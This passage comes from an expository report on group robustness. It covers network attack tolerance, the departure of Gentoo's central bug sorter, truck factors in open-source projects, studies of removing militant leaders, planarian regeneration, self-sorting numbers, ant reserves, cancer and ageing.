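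In these experiments the group survives a takeover but loses its convention. The agents coordinate as successfully afterward as they did before, so an observer who measured only coordination would notice no lasting damage. It is less clear whether the group also lost a goal, because the letters are arbitrary and each agent was trying to score points both before and after the change. The experiments more closely resemble goal displacement in a group whose members pursue a goal mainly because they expect the others to. A charity's staff might all work on malaria because their colleagues do, and switch to another disease once enough newcomers refuse to work on anything else. Staff who cared about malaria for its own sake would be less likely to switch. The agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024, so the thresholds for current models may be quite different.

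## Groups that depend on a few members

The agents in the naming game were interchangeable, so changing the population's behaviour usually took several stubborn newcomers. In other groups, one member matters far more than the rest, often because the group has organised its work efficiently.

Suppose ten people have to keep one another informed. If everyone talks to everyone else, they need 45 conversations. If they all report to one coordinator, they need only nine. For a hundred people, a coordinator reduces the number from 4,950 to 99. The coordinator also hears everything, and so notices when two people are doing the same job. But the other nine talk only to the coordinator, so if the coordinator leaves, none of them can reach anyone. If one of the nine leaves instead, the rest barely notice. When departures are random, nine out of ten are of this second kind, so an observer could watch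 the group for years and think it very robust.

### Random losses and targeted ones

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, measured this contrast in two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, known as an exponential network, links were placed at random, so most nodes had about four and none had very many. The second grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. A few dozen nodes in such a network end up with forty links or more. Physicists call this kind of network scale-free because the share of nodes with k links follows a power law. Here the share is proportional to 1/k³, so nodes with twice as many links are an eighth as common.

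The researchers then deleted nodes and measured the average number of steps between the rest. In the scale-free network, deleting 5% of the nodes at random did not change this distance, because nearly all of the deleted nodes had only a few links. Deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the exponential network, the distance rose steadily, and it hardly mattered which nodes were deleted first. Albert and colleagues also looked for the point where each network broke into small pieces, and repeated the tests on a map of the Internet and a sample of the web.

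| Network | Random deletion | Best-connected nodes deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Breaks up at about 28% | Breaks up at about 28% |
| Scale-free | Shrinks slowly, with no sharp break | Breaks up at about 18% |
| Internet (6,209 nodes) | Holds together at high rates | Breaks up at about 3% |
| Web sample (325,729 pages) | Holds together at high rates | Breaks up at about 6.7% |

The remaining nodes in these simulations never make new links, as colleagues would within days of losing a coordinator. The figures therefore describe a group at the moment of its loss. They also measure only whether members can still get messages to one another, which may be possible even after the group has stopped pursuing its goal.

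For years many researchers assumed that most real networks, including social ones, were scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 network data sets and found that only 4% met their strictest standard, while 43% showed no sign of a power law. None of the social networks met either of the two strictest standards. In 88% of the data sets, a log-normal curve fitted at least as well as a power law.

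Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that real data never follow an exact power law, just as falling objects on Earth don't follow Newton's laws as neatly as they would in empty space. They count a network as scale-free if its best-connected nodes approach a power law, whatever the rest look like. By that definition, 49% of the undirected networks they examined are scale-free. They also argue that no statistical test on finite data can settle whether a network is scale-free. *A spliced preferential attachment model for degree distributions in networks* (2025) describes an intermediate finding, that many networks follow a power law over most of their range but have fewer extremely well-connected nodes than it predicts.

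The dispute continues. To fit a power law, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which nodes count as well connected, and many nodes may fall exactly on it. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, ran 3,440 fits on Broido and Clauset's collection. In 9.9% of them, including more or fewer of the nodes at the cut-off was enough to move the network across a theoretical boundary. On one side of that boundary, an infinitely large random network stays connected no matter what share of its nodes is deleted at random, short of all of them.

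This dispute matters little to someone worried about a particular group. In a firm of forty people, for example, one can find out directly who talks to whom. A log-normal network can also have hubs, and losing one does the same harm whichever curve fits best. But the dispute does weaken the general claim that human groups, because they form social networks, will survive random turnover easily and collapse when they lose their hubs, so one has to check whether each group has hubs.

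### Alice leaves Gentoo

A community of volunteers develops Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system. Its users report faults in a public database. Before a developer can fix a fault, somebody has to read the report, check whether it duplicates an earlier one and pass it to the right person. This sorting saves a lot of effort. Of the reports that Gentoo closed between 2002 and 2012, 46% led to a fix, 24% were duplicates and 17% didn't describe a real fault.

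In *The Rise and Fall of a Central Contributor*, Zanetti, Scholtes and colleagues (2013) analyzed the sorting of 140,216 reports and interviewed three long-standing contributors, whom they call Alice, Bob and Chris. When Alice became active in October 2004, about 170 people a month were assigning reports to others. That number fell for more than three years as she took over the work. She recalls that she was "practically the only person involved" and that the work took her about four hours a day.

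This benefited Gentoo's users. While Alice was active, the typical waiting times for a first response and for a solution were less than a tenth of what they were before she came and after she left. Bob attributed this to having one person read every report, because that person is good at spotting duplicates. He thought that adding people would lower the quality.

Meanwhile, the other contributors were losing touch with one another. When the researchers deleted Alice from the records, they found that the share of the remaining contributors in the main connected group had fallen from about 75% to about 30% over two years. This is the coordinator's bargain again, although nobody at Gentoo had chosen it. People took their questions to Alice because she answered them, so they no longer needed to ask anyone else.

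Early in 2007 the project suspended Alice for a couple of weeks after a quarrel with another contributor. Response times jumped, then recovered when she came back, and the project made no plans for working without her. On 29 March 2008 she made her last contribution and left without warning. She told the researchers that she had lost her motivation because of the "disruptive social environment in the project" and growing paperwork. Chris thought that a project of Gentoo's size could hardly avoid some formality. In *The Role of Emotions in Contributors Activity*, Garcia, Zanetti and Schweitzer (2013) examined whether emotions had played a part in her departure.

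More people began assigning reports as soon as Alice left, whereas none of the other macaques took over the policing when the three males were away. But the new sorters were much slower than Alice, and unsolved reports piled up. Bob started Bug Wranglers, a project that recruited volunteers and documented how to handle a report. He considers it a success in that reports now usually contain the information they should, but he said that answering within a day was "still something to work on". By the end of 2011 the community had become much better connected, with about 95% of contributors in the main connected group, more than before Alice arrived. But in April 2012, when the records end, it was still handling faults less well than she had.

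The backlog suggests that Gentoo lost more than the improvement Alice had brought. Before she came, the community closed reports about as fast as they arrived, and after she left it no longer did. Response times, by contrast, only went back to roughly what they had been before 2004. Zanetti and colleagues caution that this is a single case and that they can't rule out other causes.

Gentoo's volunteers kept their goal of developing the same operating system, but they got worse at something the goal depended on. The group was robust to losing Alice if we allow several years for recovery. A company that had promised its customers an answer within a day would have broken that promise in the first week after a similar loss.

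### Scoring resilience

In *Struggling with change*, Schweitzer, Zingg and Casiraghi (2022) built a measure of resilience from part of the same records, covering 45,086 task assignments between January 2003 and October 2008. The measure combines two quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The first, R, reflects how evenly the work is spread. It is 1 if everybody deals with the same number of colleagues, and 0 if everybody deals only with one central person. Schweitzer and colleagues call it robustness, a much narrower use of the word than in the rest of this report. R describes only the shape of a network at one moment, so a group with perfectly even work could still abandon its purpose soon afterwards.

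The second, A, is the group's capacity to change, which they call adaptivity. In principle it depends on how many other arrangements are open to the group. For Gentoo, they estimated it by comparing the number of people assigning tasks with the number half a year earlier. The resilience score is

R(1 − A) + A(1 − R)

With R at 0.9 and A at 0.1, for instance, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

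| R (evenness) | A (capacity to change) | Score | The reasoning behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | The group has a good structure and is unlikely to lose it |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | The group has a good structure, which change could destroy |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | The group has little to lose and many ways to improve |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | The group is in a poor state and can't get out of it |

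The formula gives the same score when R and A are swapped, so a balanced group that seldom changes scores the same as a changeable group that depends on one person. If a group centralises gradually, moving in a straight line from the first row of the table to the third, its score falls from 0.82 to 0.5 at the halfway point and then climbs back to 0.82 as one member takes over nearly everything. Someone who watched only the score would worry halfway through and be reassured at the end, when a single resignation could do the most damage.

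Schweitzer and colleagues recognize that the two high-scoring states differ. They describe Gentoo under Alice as efficient but "highly vulnerable", and attribute the failure to how the group adapted: relying on her made it quicker but gradually weakened its structure without anyone noticing. They still present their framework as a means of early warning, but any warning would have to come from R and A separately. R began to fall after 2004, more than three years before Alice left, so a manager who noticed would have had plenty of time to train a second person.

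The reasoning in the third row is also doubtful. A group with a very uneven structure may have a lot to lose, as Gentoo did in 2007, when it was answering its users ten times faster than before. The second row is odd too, because a balanced group that could reorganise itself would seem better placed than most, since it wouldn't have to use that option.

It is also unclear which row Gentoo was in. Schweitzer and colleagues report that A rose at first while Alice was taking over, because she involved more developers in the work, and fell later. That rise is hard to reconcile with A depending on the number of people who assign tasks, because Zanetti and colleagues found that this number fell from October 2004 until she left. It makes more sense if A depends on the number of people who received tasks. If A was in fact low along with R, Gentoo was in the bottom row all along, and the score would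 have been a warning after all. The measure can give the same group 0.82 or 0.18 depending on who is counted, so it needs testing on many more groups before anyone relies on it.

Schweitzer and colleagues also fitted two linked equations to the rise and fall of R and A. They see a life cycle in which groups build resilience and then lose it, and suggest that a group is resilient in the long term only if it gets through more than one cycle. They say that Gentoo eventually recovered, but their data end seven months after Alice left and cover only one cycle.

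### When the core developers go

Programmers measure this kind of dependence by a project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or resign, before the project was in serious trouble. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted the fewest developers who together were the main authors of at least half of a project's files. The truck factor was one for 57% of the projects and two for another 25%, so popularity evidently doesn't prevent this dependence. OpenSSL, the encryption software behind two-thirds of web servers, had a single maintainer until 2014, according to the paper.

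In 315 of the projects (16%), every one of these core developers had stopped contributing for at least a year. Of those, 128 (41%) then gained at least one new core developer, which Avelino and colleagues count as survival. Nearly two-thirds of the surviving projects gained one within a year of the loss, and hardly any did so after the third year.

A single new developer rescued 86% of the surviving projects, so one resignation could put most of them in crisis again. Having more contributors didn't help. The surviving projects had a median of 32 developers when they lost their core, against 47 for those that didn't survive, and they were about a year younger. In many of the projects that failed to find a new maintainer, occasional contributors went on making small corrections, but nobody took charge.

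Thirty-three of the new core developers answered a survey. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 17 of them, was that they used the software themselves. Five had trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code, in some cases because the people who could grant it had disappeared. Somebody else could take over as the sailors' captain, but in these projects the power to grant access was lost when the person who held it left. Giving a deputy the password beforehand would have been an easy way to prevent this.

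Some of these losses were probably only long breaks. Avelino and colleagues checked their one-year rule and found that about 18% of core developers had at some time been away for more than a year and then returned. *Myth* (2024) summarises an earlier study of 18 projects, which found that every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped entirely for a year or more.

The truck factor can also miss the member who matters most. It is based on who wrote each file, but Alice mattered because she read reports and passed them on. An organisation that wants to know whom it can't do without has to look at who connects people and who makes decisions, as well as who produces the work. The easiest way to find out is to see what happens when someone goes on holiday. Gentoo had an unplanned test of this kind in 2007 but ignored the result.

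Finding a new maintainer doesn't guarantee that a project will keep its goal. Someone who takes over because of bugs in their company's products may steer the software towards what that company needs. A goal can also survive after the original project ends. Since the code is public, users can copy it and continue the work elsewhere, as one person told the researchers. Avelino and colleagues tracked each project in its original place, so they would presumably have counted such a case as a failure.

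### Militant groups without their leaders

Open-source projects lose their central members by accident, but governments deliberately try to remove the central members of rebel and terrorist groups, a tactic they call decapitation. Political scientists disagree about whether it works. Good Authority, a political science site, ranked the studies from most to least optimistic and found "little consensus".

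| Study | Cases | Outcome it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | 298 captures or killings of leaders, 1945–2004 | Did the group collapse within two years? | Rarely, and losing a leader may even prolong a group's life |
| Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?* | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 | Did the campaign end that year, and did the government win? | Both more likely if the attempt succeeded |
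| Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists* | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | How long did the group last? | Groups that lost leaders were more likely to end |

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure outcomes. In "When Heads Roll", Jenna Jordan tested whether a group survived for more than two years after losing its leader. Price objects that this standard is too high, because a group may take longer than two years to collapse from the loss. He compares using it to judging chemotherapy by how patients feel during treatment.

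A more serious problem is that governments don't target leaders at random times. They may find it easiest to catch a leader when his group is already losing, in which case many groups would collapse soon after losing their leaders even if the leaders made no difference. Or they may target leaders out of desperation when a group is growing, which would make the tactic look ineffective even if it helped. Comparing groups that lost a leader with groups that didn't can therefore overstate or understate the effect of removing one.

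Johnston therefore compared successful attempts with failed ones. Governments that fail to kill a leader presumably choose their moment in the same way as those that succeed, so the failures indicate what would have happened if the leaders who were removed had survived. This works only if luck determines which attempts succeed, and it often seems to. In 1916, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank half of it and became only slightly ill. Of the 118 attempts, 46 removed the leader.

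In years when an attempt against a leader succeeded, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when every attempt failed, with a margin of error from about 12 to 43 points. The government was 32 points more likely to win. Rebel attacks and deaths also fell, but only after Johnston adjusted for differences between regions and methods of attack. He then compared both groups of years with similar years that had no attempts. Failed attempts made almost no difference, so the gap seems to come from the successes rather than from failures that angered the population.

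To check that luck decided which attempts succeeded, Johnston looked for differences between the successes and the failures. He found none in government wealth, regime type or terrain, and only a possible one in population size. But none of these measures the condition of the rebel group. A group that is short of money, loyal guards and safe houses is probably both easier to hit and closer to defeat, which could account for some of the effect. Johnston's comparison is still the best of the three because it removes the largest source of error.

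Critics of decapitation argue that large movements have deep roots, that a dead leader becomes a martyr, and that a group without a centre splits into cells that are harder to find. Johnston replies that many guerrilla groups have no such roots, and that a leader's own followers sometimes betray him. He accepts that cells might survive, but says they would struggle to organise a large attack if they had little contact with each other. They would then resemble the fragments of a network that has lost its hubs, still intact but unable to act for the whole group.

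Price argues that decapitation works only if the leader matters to what the group does and is hard to replace. These conditions apply equally well to Gentoo. He thinks terrorist groups meet both more often than companies do, since their leaders have no board or regulator to restrain them and may owe their position to something no successor could have. His extreme case is God's Army, a group in Myanmar whose members believed that its leaders, twelve-year-old twins, were immune to bullets. In a later version of his analysis, losing a leader had less effect on older groups, and possibly none on the oldest. Older groups may have had time to make the leadership an office that someone else can fill. Or the groups that couldn't survive a change of leader may have ended before they grew old.

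None of the three studies measured whether a group kept its goal. A campaign counts as over when the violence drops below a certain level, but the rebels may still want what they wanted before. One of Johnston's examples is the Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna, or JVP, a communist party that rose against the government of Sri Lanka in 1971 and 1987. Each time the authorities captured its leader, Rohana Wijeweera, his commanders failed to carry out his plans, and the army soon won. Yet enough of the party survived the first defeat to rebel again under him. After Wijeweera's death in 1989, the survivors turned to elections, and in 2024 their leader, Anura Kumara Dissanayake, became president of Sri Lanka. The party achieved its 1987 goal if we describe that goal as winning power, but gave it up if we describe it as armed communist revolution.

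A captured leader may still control the group. Turkey captured Abdullah Öcalan, the head of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, in 1999, and Johnston credits the capture with the group's steep decline. But the party fought on for many years, and asked for self-government within Turkey instead of the independent state it had originally wanted. In 2025 Öcalan, still in prison, told the party to disband, and it announced that it was doing so.

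## Living groups that repair themselves

A human body replaces roughly 330 billion cells a day, most of them blood cells, so it loses members faster than any software project or rebel army. An ant colony loses workers all summer, and it has no charter from which an observer could learn its purpose. Biologists have to damage a body or a colony to find out what state it returns to afterward.

Biologists have studied self-repair most thoroughly in planarians, freshwater flatworms about a centimetre long. If someone cuts a planarian into pieces, each piece regrows what it lacks, rescales the rest to fit, and stops when it is a complete small worm. Biologists call the shape at which regrowth stops the target morphology. Some planarians have very disorderly genomes because they reproduce by tearing themselves in two and pass on any mutation that doesn't kill a stem cell. They still regrow the right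 anatomy almost every time, according to *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*.

Bodies can also reach their usual shape from an unusual starting point. *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?* cites an experiment in which most tadpoles with misplaced facial organs still became largely normal frogs. If each organ had moved a fixed distance, the frogs' faces would have been scrambled. In Flint's terms, the frog's face has a wide basin of attraction.

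### Two heads from the same genome

Most cells keep a small voltage across their outer membrane. Neighbouring cells exchange charged atoms through tiny channels called gap junctions, so a change in one cell's voltage can affect the next. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, thinks these voltages help determine what a wounded worm grows. His group tested the idea in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, 2017).

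The researchers cut the heads and tails off genetically identical planarians and kept the trunks for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. They then moved the worms to plain water. Octanol leaves the tissue within about a day. After three weeks, a quarter of the trunks had grown a head at each end. Nearly all the rest looked normal. The researchers at first thought the treatment had not affected these worms, but then they cut them again.

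| Worms | What they were cut and kept in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | 25% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Water | 100% grew two heads again |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | A drug that changes cell voltage | 34% went back to one head |
| Normal-looking after octanol | The same drug | 1% grew two heads |

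The normal-looking worms had changed too, but the change wasn't visible until they had to rebuild themselves. Their tails had the usual gene activity and distribution of dividing cells. Only a voltage-sensitive dye revealed a difference, a head-like voltage near the tail. The comparison focused on worms that later grew two heads, so it is unclear whether the others had the same pattern. The dye also reaches only the outermost few layers of cells.

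A mutation is an unlikely explanation. Octanol isn't known to cause mutations in these worms, and a mutation would hardly affect a steady quarter of them and then disappear after treatment with a different drug. The extra heads don't carry the information either, because the researchers cut them off and threw them away each time. *On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory* points out that a one-headed and a two-headed worm can be trimmed to identically shaped trunks, which still regrow different numbers of heads. Something other than the trunk's shape must therefore determine how many heads grow back.

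This suggests that the worm has a stored target which an outsider can alter without replacing any of its members. A two-headed worm repairs itself as reliably as a normal one, but towards a different shape, as Flint's builders would after someone swapped a page of their blueprint. Although worms of this species are robust to losing their heads, they are fragile to three days of blocked communication.

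Levin's group describes the stored state as a memory. *Darwin's agential materials* holds that the same cells can carry "multiple representations" of the shape to be built, and *Bioelectric networks* compares the treatment to planting a false memory in a brain. A sceptic can accept every result in the table and still deny that anything in the worm represents a number of heads, because a state can persist without representing what it brings about, as the position of a light switch does.

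On this rival reading, the mechanism simply has two stable outcomes. *Continuum percolation theory of epimorphic regeneration* (2017) models a worm in an electric field that opposes its head-to-tail polarity. A weak field has no effect. A stronger one cancels the polarity, so the two ends no longer differ and both grow heads. An even stronger field reverses the polarity, and the head grows where the tail should be. In this model, the worm grows two heads because it has lost the information that distinguishes front from back, so it needs no instruction to grow two heads.

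The model that Durant and colleagues propose fits this reading fairly well. In it, a signal running from front to back normally ensures that the rear wound grows a tail. Blocking the gap junctions interrupts the signal, and the wound then grows a head or a tail at random. If a tail grows, it has the wrong voltage, which prevents the signal from restarting, so the outcome is random after the next cut too. A normal-looking worm in this state has lost the signal that made one head certain, rather than gained a plan for two heads.

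One way to choose between the readings is to ask how many settings the mechanism can hold, as a thermostat can be set to any temperature in its range but a light switch has only two positions. The evidence is mixed. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that the same kind of blockade in another species produced heads shaped like those of three other planarian species. That is more than two outcomes, but still a short list of shapes that evolution had already produced. Deer are better evidence for a stored setting. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes how, after a deer sheds a wounded branched antler, the antlers it grows in later years can have an extra point where the wound was, a location that a mechanism with only two outcomes couldn't record.

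Other experiments suggest that a planarian doesn't compare its whole body with a plan. *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance* found that misplaced organs can keep renewing their cells for long periods instead of moving or disappearing. In *Nuclear receptor NR4A is required for patterning at the ends*, worms with one gene suppressed never settled into a stable pattern. Many biologists explain regeneration through genes that are active in different parts of the body, mostly in muscle, and guide new cells to the right zone. *map3k1 is required for spatial restriction of progenitor differentiation in planarians* (2026) lists several whose suppression makes eyes appear too far forward, back or to one side. These genes provide local directions rather than a plan for the whole body. They may well work together with voltage, but they alone don't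 explain why three days in octanol should have a permanent effect.

Under either reading, an observer can predict that a two-headed worm will grow two heads again, and Jørgensen and colleagues would require no more than that of a goal. The readings differ on what else someone could make the worm do. If the worm has a stored setting, someone who learned the code might be able to specify quite different bodies, whereas if it has two stable outcomes, they could only switch it between those two.

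### Numbers that sort themselves

A much simpler system lets us see every rule its members follow. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, took methods that programmers use to sort lists and removed the central program that normally moves the items. Instead, each of 100 numbers in a row moved itself. Under one rule, based on a method called bubble sort, a number swaps places with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger. Under another, based on selection sort, each number has a target position, at first the far left, and swaps with the number there if that number is larger.

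The researchers then froze one, two or three of the numbers. Some frozen numbers couldn't start a move, but other numbers could still move them. The rest couldn't move at all. The researchers counted an error wherever a number was smaller than the one before it.

| Frozen numbers | Neighbour rule, can be pushed | Target rule, can be pushed | Neighbour rule, immovable | Target rule, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
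| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

These are averages over 100 runs. The row had fewer errors when the numbers moved themselves than when they were centrally controlled, and with one frozen number that others could push, the neighbour rule sorted the whole row every time. In most other conditions the row was nearly but not completely sorted by this measure.

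The measure understates how much disorder the neighbour rule leaves. Suppose the row is 6, 4, 5, 1, 3 and the 5 can't move. Numbers that swap only with their neighbours can't get past it, so each side sorts itself separately and the row ends as 4, 6, 5, 1, 3. That counts as only two errors, although the 1 and the 3 are at the wrong end. An immovable number can cause at most two errors this way, however many others it keeps on the wrong side, and the averages in the table are just below two per immovable number. Numbers following the target rule can jump over the obstacle, and they average about one error per immovable number, which is what we would expect if all the others were in order. A single blocked member can therefore divide a group whose members deal only with their neighbours, even though each part may look orderly on its own.

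Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the numbers often moved further from the sorted order before getting closer to it, and that under the neighbour rule they did this more when more numbers were frozen. Their rules included no instruction to do this and no check on whether the row was becoming more orderly. This is a surprising finding about an old method. But the group had no goal to lose, because the ordering rule was built into every number and would have been built into any replacement.

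Two further tests with mixed rows support this objection. When the researchers mixed numbers that used different methods to reach the same order, the row always sorted itself completely. A mixture of the two rules above took about 1,741 swaps, compared with 2,449 for the neighbour rule alone and 1,096 for the target rule alone. When they mixed numbers sorting into rising order with numbers sorting into falling order, the row never sorted. At the start, about 50% of the numbers were larger than the one before, as expected by chance, and this share settled at 42.5%, 73.7% or 38.3%, depending on the methods. The row is robust to members that can't act and to members that use a different method, but not to members with a different goal. The same objection partly applies to bodies, since nearly all their cells carry the same genome. The two-headed worm is more interesting because its cells built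 something different without a change in their genome.

### The ants' reserve

*Explaining workers' inactivity in social colonies from first principles* notes that more than half the workers in a colony of social insects, such as ants, may be inactive at any time. The usual explanation is that they are a reserve that can take over when other workers die.

*Who needs 'lazy' workers?* (Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus, 2017) tested this on 20 colonies of small ants from the mountains of Arizona, with 1,307 workers in total. The researchers painted each ant with its own combination of colours, filmed the colonies for five minutes on each of three days, and recorded each ant's activity every second. On average, the ants spent 17% of their time on work such as foraging and caring for the young, and 61% standing still. The researchers then removed a fifth of each colony and filmed the remaining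 ants one and two weeks later. Five colonies lost their most active workers, nine lost their least active, and six lost workers picked at random.

The colonies that lost their busiest ants were about as active a week later as they had been before, and ants that had been idle were now working. The colonies that lost their idlest ants didn't replace them, and the average time spent inactive was still lower two weeks later. A colony therefore seems to maintain its amount of work but not its reserve of idle ants. Only five colonies lost their busiest ants, so finding no significant drop in activity doesn't prove that they recovered completely, but the fact that idle ants became active is good evidence that they took over the work.

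A simple mechanism could produce both results. Suppose three ants start feeding the larvae when the larvae's hunger reaches 2, 5 and 8 respectively on some scale. The first ant keeps hunger near 2, so the other two never start. If she dies, hunger rises to 5 and the second ant begins to work, without any ant noticing that another is missing. If the third ant dies instead, hunger stays near 2 and nothing prompts the colony to replace her. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2016), in *Lazy workers are necessary for long-term sustainability in insect societies*, found that simulated colonies lasted longer when workers had different thresholds for starting work than when they all had the same one, because rested ants could replace active ones.

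After an early loss uses up some of the reserve, the colony has fewer idle ants to replace lost workers if a second loss soon follows, like Sunehag's system after it has lost one of its two copies. The colony's daily work doesn't reveal this vulnerability. Two weeks is too short to tell whether a colony would eventually rebuild its reserve by raising more young. Other insects may not use their idle workers in this way. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* reports that when researchers removed the busiest bumblebees before the nest needed defending or cooling, the idle ones stayed idle and the already active bees worked harder.

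### Cells that multiply for themselves

An idle ant leaves her colony with less food, but a body's cells can do far more harm because they descend from single-celled ancestors that divided whenever conditions allowed. In an animal, most cells have to stop dividing when the tissue is complete, and many have to die when signalled. A mutation that frees a cell from these limits gives it more descendants than its neighbours, and further mutations among those descendants can free them from the remaining limits, producing a cancer. It is reasonable to say that cancer cells have returned to a goal of their own, because this helps us predict that they will multiply, spread and become resistant to drugs. They usually die with the body, but a few lineages have survived, including a tumour that has passed from dog to dog for thousands of years.

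Animals have several defences against cancer. Cells repair most damage to their DNA before they divide. If the damage is too great, the protein p53 can stop the cell from dividing or make it destroy itself, and about half of human cancers carry a mutation in its gene. Most cells can divide only a limited number of times. Healthy cells tend to stop dividing when their neighbours crowd them, and immune cells kill some of the abnormal ones. Elephants, which have many more cells than people but less cancer than expected for their size, carry about twenty copies of the p53 gene.

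Turnover is also a defence. The body sheds cells on the surface of the gut in less than a week, so a mutant there usually disappears before it can do harm. Only the stem cells in small pits below the surface stay long enough to accumulate several mutations. A group can protect its goal in the same way if most members leave soon and only a few, whom it watches closely, can shape later members.

The defences work best if they fail independently. Suppose a cell has to lose three of them to become cancerous, and each fails independently in one cell in 10,000. All three then fail in one cell in a trillion, or about 30 of the body's 30 trillion cells. If a fault in DNA repair weakens all three defences, making each failure ten times as likely, the number rises to about 30,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show why people who inherit faulty repair genes have a much higher risk of some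 cancers.

Levin's group puts more emphasis on communication. In its view, cells that close their gap junctions are cut off from the tissue's shared goal and go back to multiplying and migrating as single-celled organisms do. *Atavistic Genetic Expression Dissociation (AGED) During Aging* (2025) likewise describes cancer as a loss of coordination towards the tissue's goals. If so, a healthy environment might sometimes make cancer cells behave normally again. The most striking evidence is from 1975, when Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee put aggressive cancer cells into early mouse embryos and normal mice resulted. But those cells came from a kind of tumour that closely resembles embryonic tissue. Many other cancers carry mutations that healthy neighbouring cells can't undo, so restoring communication is unlikely to be enough for most of them.

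### Ageing after the job is done

In *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025) propose that a body begins to fall apart because it has achieved its goal. While an embryo develops, its cells work towards a shared shape. Once the shape is complete, they have no shared goal left to coordinate them, and the group slowly dissolves into individual cells. Most other theories attribute ageing to accumulated damage or to genes that help early in life but do harm later. Pio-Lopez and colleagues think damage speeds up ageing but isn't the root cause.

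Pio-Lopez and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated tissue of 256 cells on a 16-by-16 grid. Each cell contains the same small neural network and adjusts its state according to its neighbours' states. An evolutionary procedure repeatedly selected and varied the networks until the cells could form a smiling face within 35 steps. The researchers then let the tissue run for 1,500 steps. In typical runs, one eye disappeared after 600 or 700 steps and both were gone by about 900, while the outline of the face stayed largely intact.

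They also damaged the tissue in four ways. The face collapsed at around step 400 under steadily rising noise, and it deteriorated quickly once they had gradually cut about half the links between cells. When they made the cells act less and less reliably, the face lasted until about step 800. Gradual random changes to the networks did surprisingly little harm in most runs.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. The procedure never selected for tissue that lasted beyond step 35, so there was little reason to expect the face to last indefinitely. The scoring rule rewarded networks for completing the face early and holding it until step 35, but it also deducted points for each step in which no cell changed type, which penalised a finished tissue for staying as it was. Biologists have argued since the 1950s that evolution does little to preserve bodies after they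 have reproduced, and the simulation fits that older idea at least as well as it fits the loss of a goal.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues also say that the decline occurs even without noise, but the tissue that lost its eyes was exposed to a constant level of random noise. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run it without noise and compare it with a tissue selected to maintain itself. They plan to do the second of these tests. They acknowledge that their results don't prove that this mechanism drives ageing in real animals. Levin's laboratory has a research agreement with a company that works on ageing, which is another reason to wait for tests by others.

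Their repair experiment comes closer to separating a lost goal from a lost ability. When an eye deteriorated, the researchers reset only its incorrect cells to their starting state. Between 5 and 15 such repairs were usually enough to stabilise the face for 1,000 steps, or about six if they included the cells around the eyes. Resetting the whole eye worked badly, and they had to do it repeatedly. The cells could evidently still build an eye. But the researchers identified the incorrect cells by comparing them with the original design, so they were the ones keeping the goal, like the officers who remind soldiers which crossing to defend.

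Real adults do have some goal of maintenance. A forty-year-old's skin closes after a cut, and the lining of the gut renews itself for decades. Pio-Lopez and colleagues accept that local repair continues for a time but argue that coordination across the whole body disappears. They predict that animals that never stop growing or regenerating age very little, and cite planarians, lobsters and some sharks. *Changes in Regenerative Capacity through Lifespan* also reports negligible ageing in planarians and salamanders. But this evidence doesn't favour their theory over the damage theory, because an animal that regenerates well also gets rid of damaged tissue.

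*From Autonomy to Integration, From Integration to Dynamically Balanced Integrated Co-existence* (2021) takes almost the opposite view. It describes ageing as a consequence of keeping cells under control. Complex animals restrict the independence of their cells so that tissues can specialise and work together, but the same restrictions prevent the cells from returning to an earlier state and rebuilding what wears out. Pio-Lopez and colleagues' account implies that an old body needs to coordinate its cells more firmly, whereas this one implies that it needs to give them more freedom, even though a cell with more freedom to divide is also closer to becoming a cancer.

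## Predicting which groups will stay coherent under stress

Human bodies age in similar ways, so an insurer can use a mortality table to forecast fairly accurately how many of its sixty-year-old customers will die next year. Nobody has such a table for groups, so a donor has to find another way to estimate how likely a charity is to keep doing the same work after its founder retires.

The estimate needs everything that the definition of robustness needs: a group, a goal, a class of disturbances and an allowance for recovery. It also needs the probability of each disturbance. Let d stand for anything that might happen to the group over the period, including nothing at all. Then

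P(goal kept) = the sum, over every d, of P(d) × P(goal kept if d happens)

A fragile group can therefore still be very likely to last. A sailing club that keeps its only records in a wooden hut is fragile to fire, but if the hut has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down each year, there is about a 99% chance that it won't burn down in the next five years.

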